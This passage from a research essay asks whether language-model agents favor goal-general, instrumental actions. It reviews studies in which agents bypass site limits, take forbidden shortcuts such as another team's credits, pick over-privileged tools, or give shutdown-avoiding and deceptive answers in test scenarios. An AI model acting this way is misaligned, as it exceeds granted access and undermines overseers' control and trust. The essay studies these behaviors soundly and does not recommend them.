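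Under AlphaZero's rule, these priors could decide which actions a small search examines. If the leading action is worth 0.6, as before, an untried action with a prior of 0.30 gets its first simulation after about 2 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.07 gets its first after about 33. Suppose the goal is unfamiliar, so the general action has the prior of 0.30 and the right specific action has the prior of 0.07. A planner with a budget of 20 simulations would then examine the general action but never the specific one. With a familiar goal, it would examine both almost immediately.

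Experiments with new tasks give this reply some support. Galashov and colleagues trained default policies on one task, then used them to train a four-legged walker on another, which was to push a box to one target and then walk to a different one. The walker learned significantly faster than when the default policy had to be learned from scratch. The most general policy, trained only on walking to targets, was useful, but a narrower one trained on pushing boxes helped more, and it helped most when its inputs also included the box's location.

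Tirumala and colleagues found much the same on a similar task, where many agents learned to walk to a target but never discovered the larger reward for also moving a box. A default policy that could sense the agent's body and the box learned to push the box around, and agents trained with it learned fastest. They point out that a default policy that had learned to move towards the targets might work better if a later task penalised touching the box.

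## What language-model agents propose and do

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it either calls a tool, such as a search engine or a file editor, or writes an answer. Its learned prior comes from text and training tasks that cover far more goals than a set of mazes. If learning across many goals makes a planner favor goal-general actions, these agents should favor such actions.

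### Needed now or gathered for later

Suppose the man with six errands withdraws cash because a market stall has just refused his card. The cash is then a direct means to his current errand. If he instead withdraws it with no particular purchase in mind, because cash is often useful, he is favoring a goal-general action. An observer who sees only the withdrawal can't tell which reason he had.

A language-model agent that seeks extra access because its task is blocked is trying to finish that task, so its behavior is not evidence of a general preference for access. Evidence for such a preference has to come from agents that gather resources, information or options they don't need for their current task.

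Some alarming behavior fails this test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did things on real websites that nobody had intended, with minimal real-world impact. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence, in which the model couldn't finish its task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Such workarounds are a fault in an agent, but they are direct means to the assigned task.

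### Scenarios that suggest the behavior

Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). The test has 76 written scenarios in six categories: avoiding being switched off, breaking into computers, self-copying, concealing bad behavior, pretending to share developers' aims, and deceiving people. The model being tested writes a response to each scenario, and a second language model judges whether the response expresses the kind of reasoning that scenario tests for.

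In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the test to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through the later stages of its training. After the model had learned from example answers, 19 of its 76 responses counted as instrumental. After it had also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, 29 did. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The count rose to 35 early in that stage and fell to 9 by the end.

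If practice at solving many problems taught a model to value actions that serve many goals, the count should have kept rising. Its fall is only weak evidence against this idea, because a reward for a correct proof or a working program gives a model little reason to gather anything. The scores also depend on the judge. At the peak, a second judge agreed with the first on only 42 of the 76 responses, though at the end they agreed on 67.

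Few of these scenarios could pass the test anyway. Alparslan and colleagues count 44 of the 76 as presenting people as an obstacle, so getting around them is a means to the scenario's objective. None of the categories covers saving money, gathering information or keeping options open for their own sake. Some prompts also describe the behavior explicitly, so the model doesn't have to generate the idea.

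*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) measures how much a sentence or two in the prompt can change the rate of instrumental answers. It compares the rates on the same 76 scenarios with two different short endings. One encourages the model to preserve its ability to act and keep control of the resources it needs to finish. The other tells it to be transparent and accept being overridden. If a model gives instrumental answers only with the encouraging ending, it is following a suggestion, and those answers reveal little about what it would propose unprompted.

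### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such suggestions. They gave ten models seven jobs on a simulated computer system, such as keeping cloud services running on a short budget or submitting a training job before a deadline. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never pointed out, so the agent had to find it among the files and tools. Several shortcuts would give the agent something generally useful, such as another team's credits, a more powerful account, or a machine that stays switched on.

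The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Each job had eight versions, which varied conditions such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut and whether it helped with the task. The table shows six of these versions. Four of its counts are calculated from percentage differences in the paper.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
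| Shortcut forbidden, official route open, success described as critical | 4 |
| Rules on the shortcut vague, official route open | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful for the task | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, and in the 37 runs it produced, the shortcut was a direct means to the task. The agents' behavior before the shortcut also suggests this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited all 86 cases and confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83. Of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first in 74 and explained the shortcut in terms of the task in 78.

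The version with a permitted but useless shortcut comes closest to testing whether agents favor actions that serve many goals. An agent could have taken spare credits or a better account without breaking a rule, and this happened in 1 of 210 runs. If the runs were independent, a true rate of up to about 2.6% would fit that result. But the jobs were short and no others followed, so an agent had no later job to save resources for.

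One of the seven jobs did involve the future. Agents resolved customer support tickets, and the shortcut was to store unapproved notes for later sessions, much like gathering information for goals that haven't arrived yet. Agents seldom took this shortcut, even though the notes were useful in all but one version of the job. Three other jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, so this job and the remaining three together had 13, out of 960 runs.

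The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. An agent seeking the credits for general use would still have had a reason to take them when it could report a problem.

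Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Hopman and colleagues (2026) on self-preservation, gaining resources and protecting goals in realistic settings. The rates of these behaviors were also low, but they depended heavily on whether the prompt included snippets encouraging the agent to act on its own initiative.

An agent with no task has no present need, so anything it gathered would pass the test. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports on agents that ran in a continuous loop with only the instruction to "do what you want". They settled into three patterns of behavior, and each model's tendencies were stable across runs. However, the agents could only store memories and exchange messages with an operator. They had no access to money, accounts or computing power, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would gather any.

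### More access than the task requires

Agents often use more authority than they need, which looks more like a general preference for access. An agent that has to look up a meeting might use a tool that reads the calendar, or one that can also open all the user's email and files. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios around such choices. Each offers three standard tools and three with higher privileges, and any of the six can complete the task alone. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones.

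Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The small model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

These rates need a baseline. Suppose an agent picks one of the six tools at random on every turn and stops as soon as one works. It has a 1/2 chance of starting with a high-privilege tool. If it starts with a standard tool, that call fails, and on the second turn it has a 1/2 chance of picking a high-privilege tool and a 1/3 chance of picking a new standard tool, which also fails. On the third turn the chance of a high-privilege tool is again 1/2. In total, the random agent counts as over-privileged in

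$$\frac12+\frac12\left(\frac12+\frac13\times\frac12\right)=\frac56$$

of scenarios, or 83%. Every model in the experiment scored lower than that overall, so the results show too little care about privilege more than they show an appetite for it.

Failures also explain most of the cases that Yang and colleagues break down. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The 48 choices that followed a failure were responses to an obstacle, even if hasty ones. The other 5 make up less than 1% of the scenarios, and even there the tool did the job the user had asked for, with the extra access coming as part of the tool.

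The pattern is less clear when the results are separated by kind of excess. The table shows, for each of four models, the share of scenarios of each kind in which it used too much privilege.

| Kind of excess | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping safety checks | 87.1% | 29.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Higher authority | 83.5% | 37.4% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| More data than needed | 54.5% | 38.4% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
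| Access or effects that last too long | 49.5% | 29.7% | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Wider reach than needed | 37.4% | 22.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

For most of the eleven models, the most common kinds were higher authority and skipped checks, both of which help to get a stubborn task done. Wider reach, which would help with other tasks, was usually the rarest. But the two most careful models in the table went wrong most often with access or effects that outlast the task, and lasting access keeps options open. The numbers are small, and they combine first choices with choices made after a failure. Even so, a supporter of goal-general actions would most want to see this part of the data broken down further.

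An agent may also overuse privilege because it hasn't noticed how much privilege a tool has. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description giving its access type and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The notes lowered the rate of premature high-privilege choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes in the same format about response times did not lower it.

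On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the agent's use of a high-privilege tool until every standard tool had failed once, even though a second call to any standard tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools helped more. In the best case, the share of tasks that an agent completed without any high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. An agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had little reason to respond to a label showing that a tool gave more access.

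### Looking things up too often and too seldom

Gathering information is the clearest case of agents overusing an action that serves many goals. *SMART* (2025) defines tool overuse as using outside tools for questions that a model could answer from what it has already learned. Two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, called tools repeatedly across 50 questions that ideally required none. On some questions, using a tool led a model to a wrong answer when it could have answered correctly without one.

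*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports the same habit on a larger scale. On 750 easy tasks, the small model Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, about two per task.

*SMART* and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* give only partial support to the view that agents rank actions that serve many goals highly. An agent that searches unnecessarily is still trying to answer the current question. It has misjudged what the task needs and isn't collecting facts for later.

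*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) provides a cleaner case because none of the available tools was relevant to the question. Leading models still called one 19.8% of the time, and the error rate for open-source models rose to 37.5%. The paper attributes this to weak reasoning. The calls also resemble those of a default policy that ignores the current goal, which would give tool calls a high probability because they helped with many past tasks, even when they can't help with this one. But a user who provides tools seems to expect the agent to use them, which could also explain the calls.

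Agents can also look up too little. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes prompts that discouraged tool use. These prompts reduced calls on easy tasks, as intended, but also on hard tasks where the model needed the information, and accuracy fell most on the hard tasks. Asking models to reason before acting similarly removed some calls that hard tasks required, along with some unnecessary ones.

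These prompts act like a fixed penalty on every call, regardless of the call's value. Suppose a search adds nothing on an easy question but raises the chance of a correct answer by 40 percentage points on a hard one. A planner that weighed the benefit of each search against the computation it uses would skip only the useless searches. An agent that simply becomes more reluctant to search skips both kinds. Its errors then look like a bias against gathering information, whereas its earlier errors looked like a bias towards it, but it may be just as poor at judging when information is useful.

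The agents in *Instrumental Choices* usually found out what they needed to know before taking a shortcut. In 69 of the 83 confirmed cases, they first opened the relevant policy or a document that set out its limits. In the other 14, they opened neither.

### Limits on tokens, time and money

The two views of limited search imply different behaviour as an agent's computing budget shrinks. If the agent's prior depends little on the goal, the few candidates it still examines should include actions that serve many goals. If the agent quickly recognises a good direct action, it should drop those more general actions first.

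Experiments have barely tested whether limited computing makes language-model agents favor actions that serve many goals. Yang and colleagues stopped every run after five turns, and Alparslan and colleagues capped every response at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Neither study varied its limit, so the results don't show what effect a larger or smaller one would have had. Several jobs in *Instrumental Choices* involved a shortage of money or time, but the shortage was part of the job and didn't limit the agent's thinking. Describing success as critical left the number of shortcuts at 4 out of 210.

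Agents do seem to respond to information about prices and privileges. Parkinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents were more careful about the cost of tools when given information about a budget, and their own privilege labels changed agents' choices although nothing was charged. But such information changes how an agent compares actions, whereas the argument concerns limits, such as a token limit, on how many actions it can compare.

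### Written plans and completed actions

A low rate of action is compatible with an action that agents consider all the time. The rate at which an agent takes an action is the product of two others:

$$P(\text{taken})=P(\text{proposed})\times P(\text{selected}\mid\text{proposed})$$

In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. The agents may have thought of the shortcut in every run and become more willing to take it when blocked. Or they may have taken it whenever they thought of it, and being blocked made them look for it. Both explanations fit the action rates. Both also fit the fact that most of the agents tried the official route first, because an agent can think of the shortcut early and hold it in reserve.

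The scenarios from Yang and colleagues give the agent a list of all six tools, so the results cover only how it selects among them, not which options it would propose itself.

Counting what agents mention in their written reasoning separately from what they do would be more informative. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) counted covert misbehavior this way and found that it appeared only in the reasoning in some runs and only in the actions in others. Both kinds of mismatch would also complicate a count of goal-general actions, because an agent may save resources without writing about it, or write about saving them and then not do it.

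An agent that proposes an action but doesn't take it hasn't necessarily decided against it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, two Llama models wrote that they were going to call a tool and then never produced a valid call. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Counting only actions would miss that these models repeatedly proposed getting information in their reasoning.

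Counting proposals also requires checking the runs in which the agent took no shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited every run with a shortcut, but only selected examples of the others for comparison. In one version of the budget job, safe savings left the agent 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, which doesn't show whether it rejected the transfer or never thought of it.
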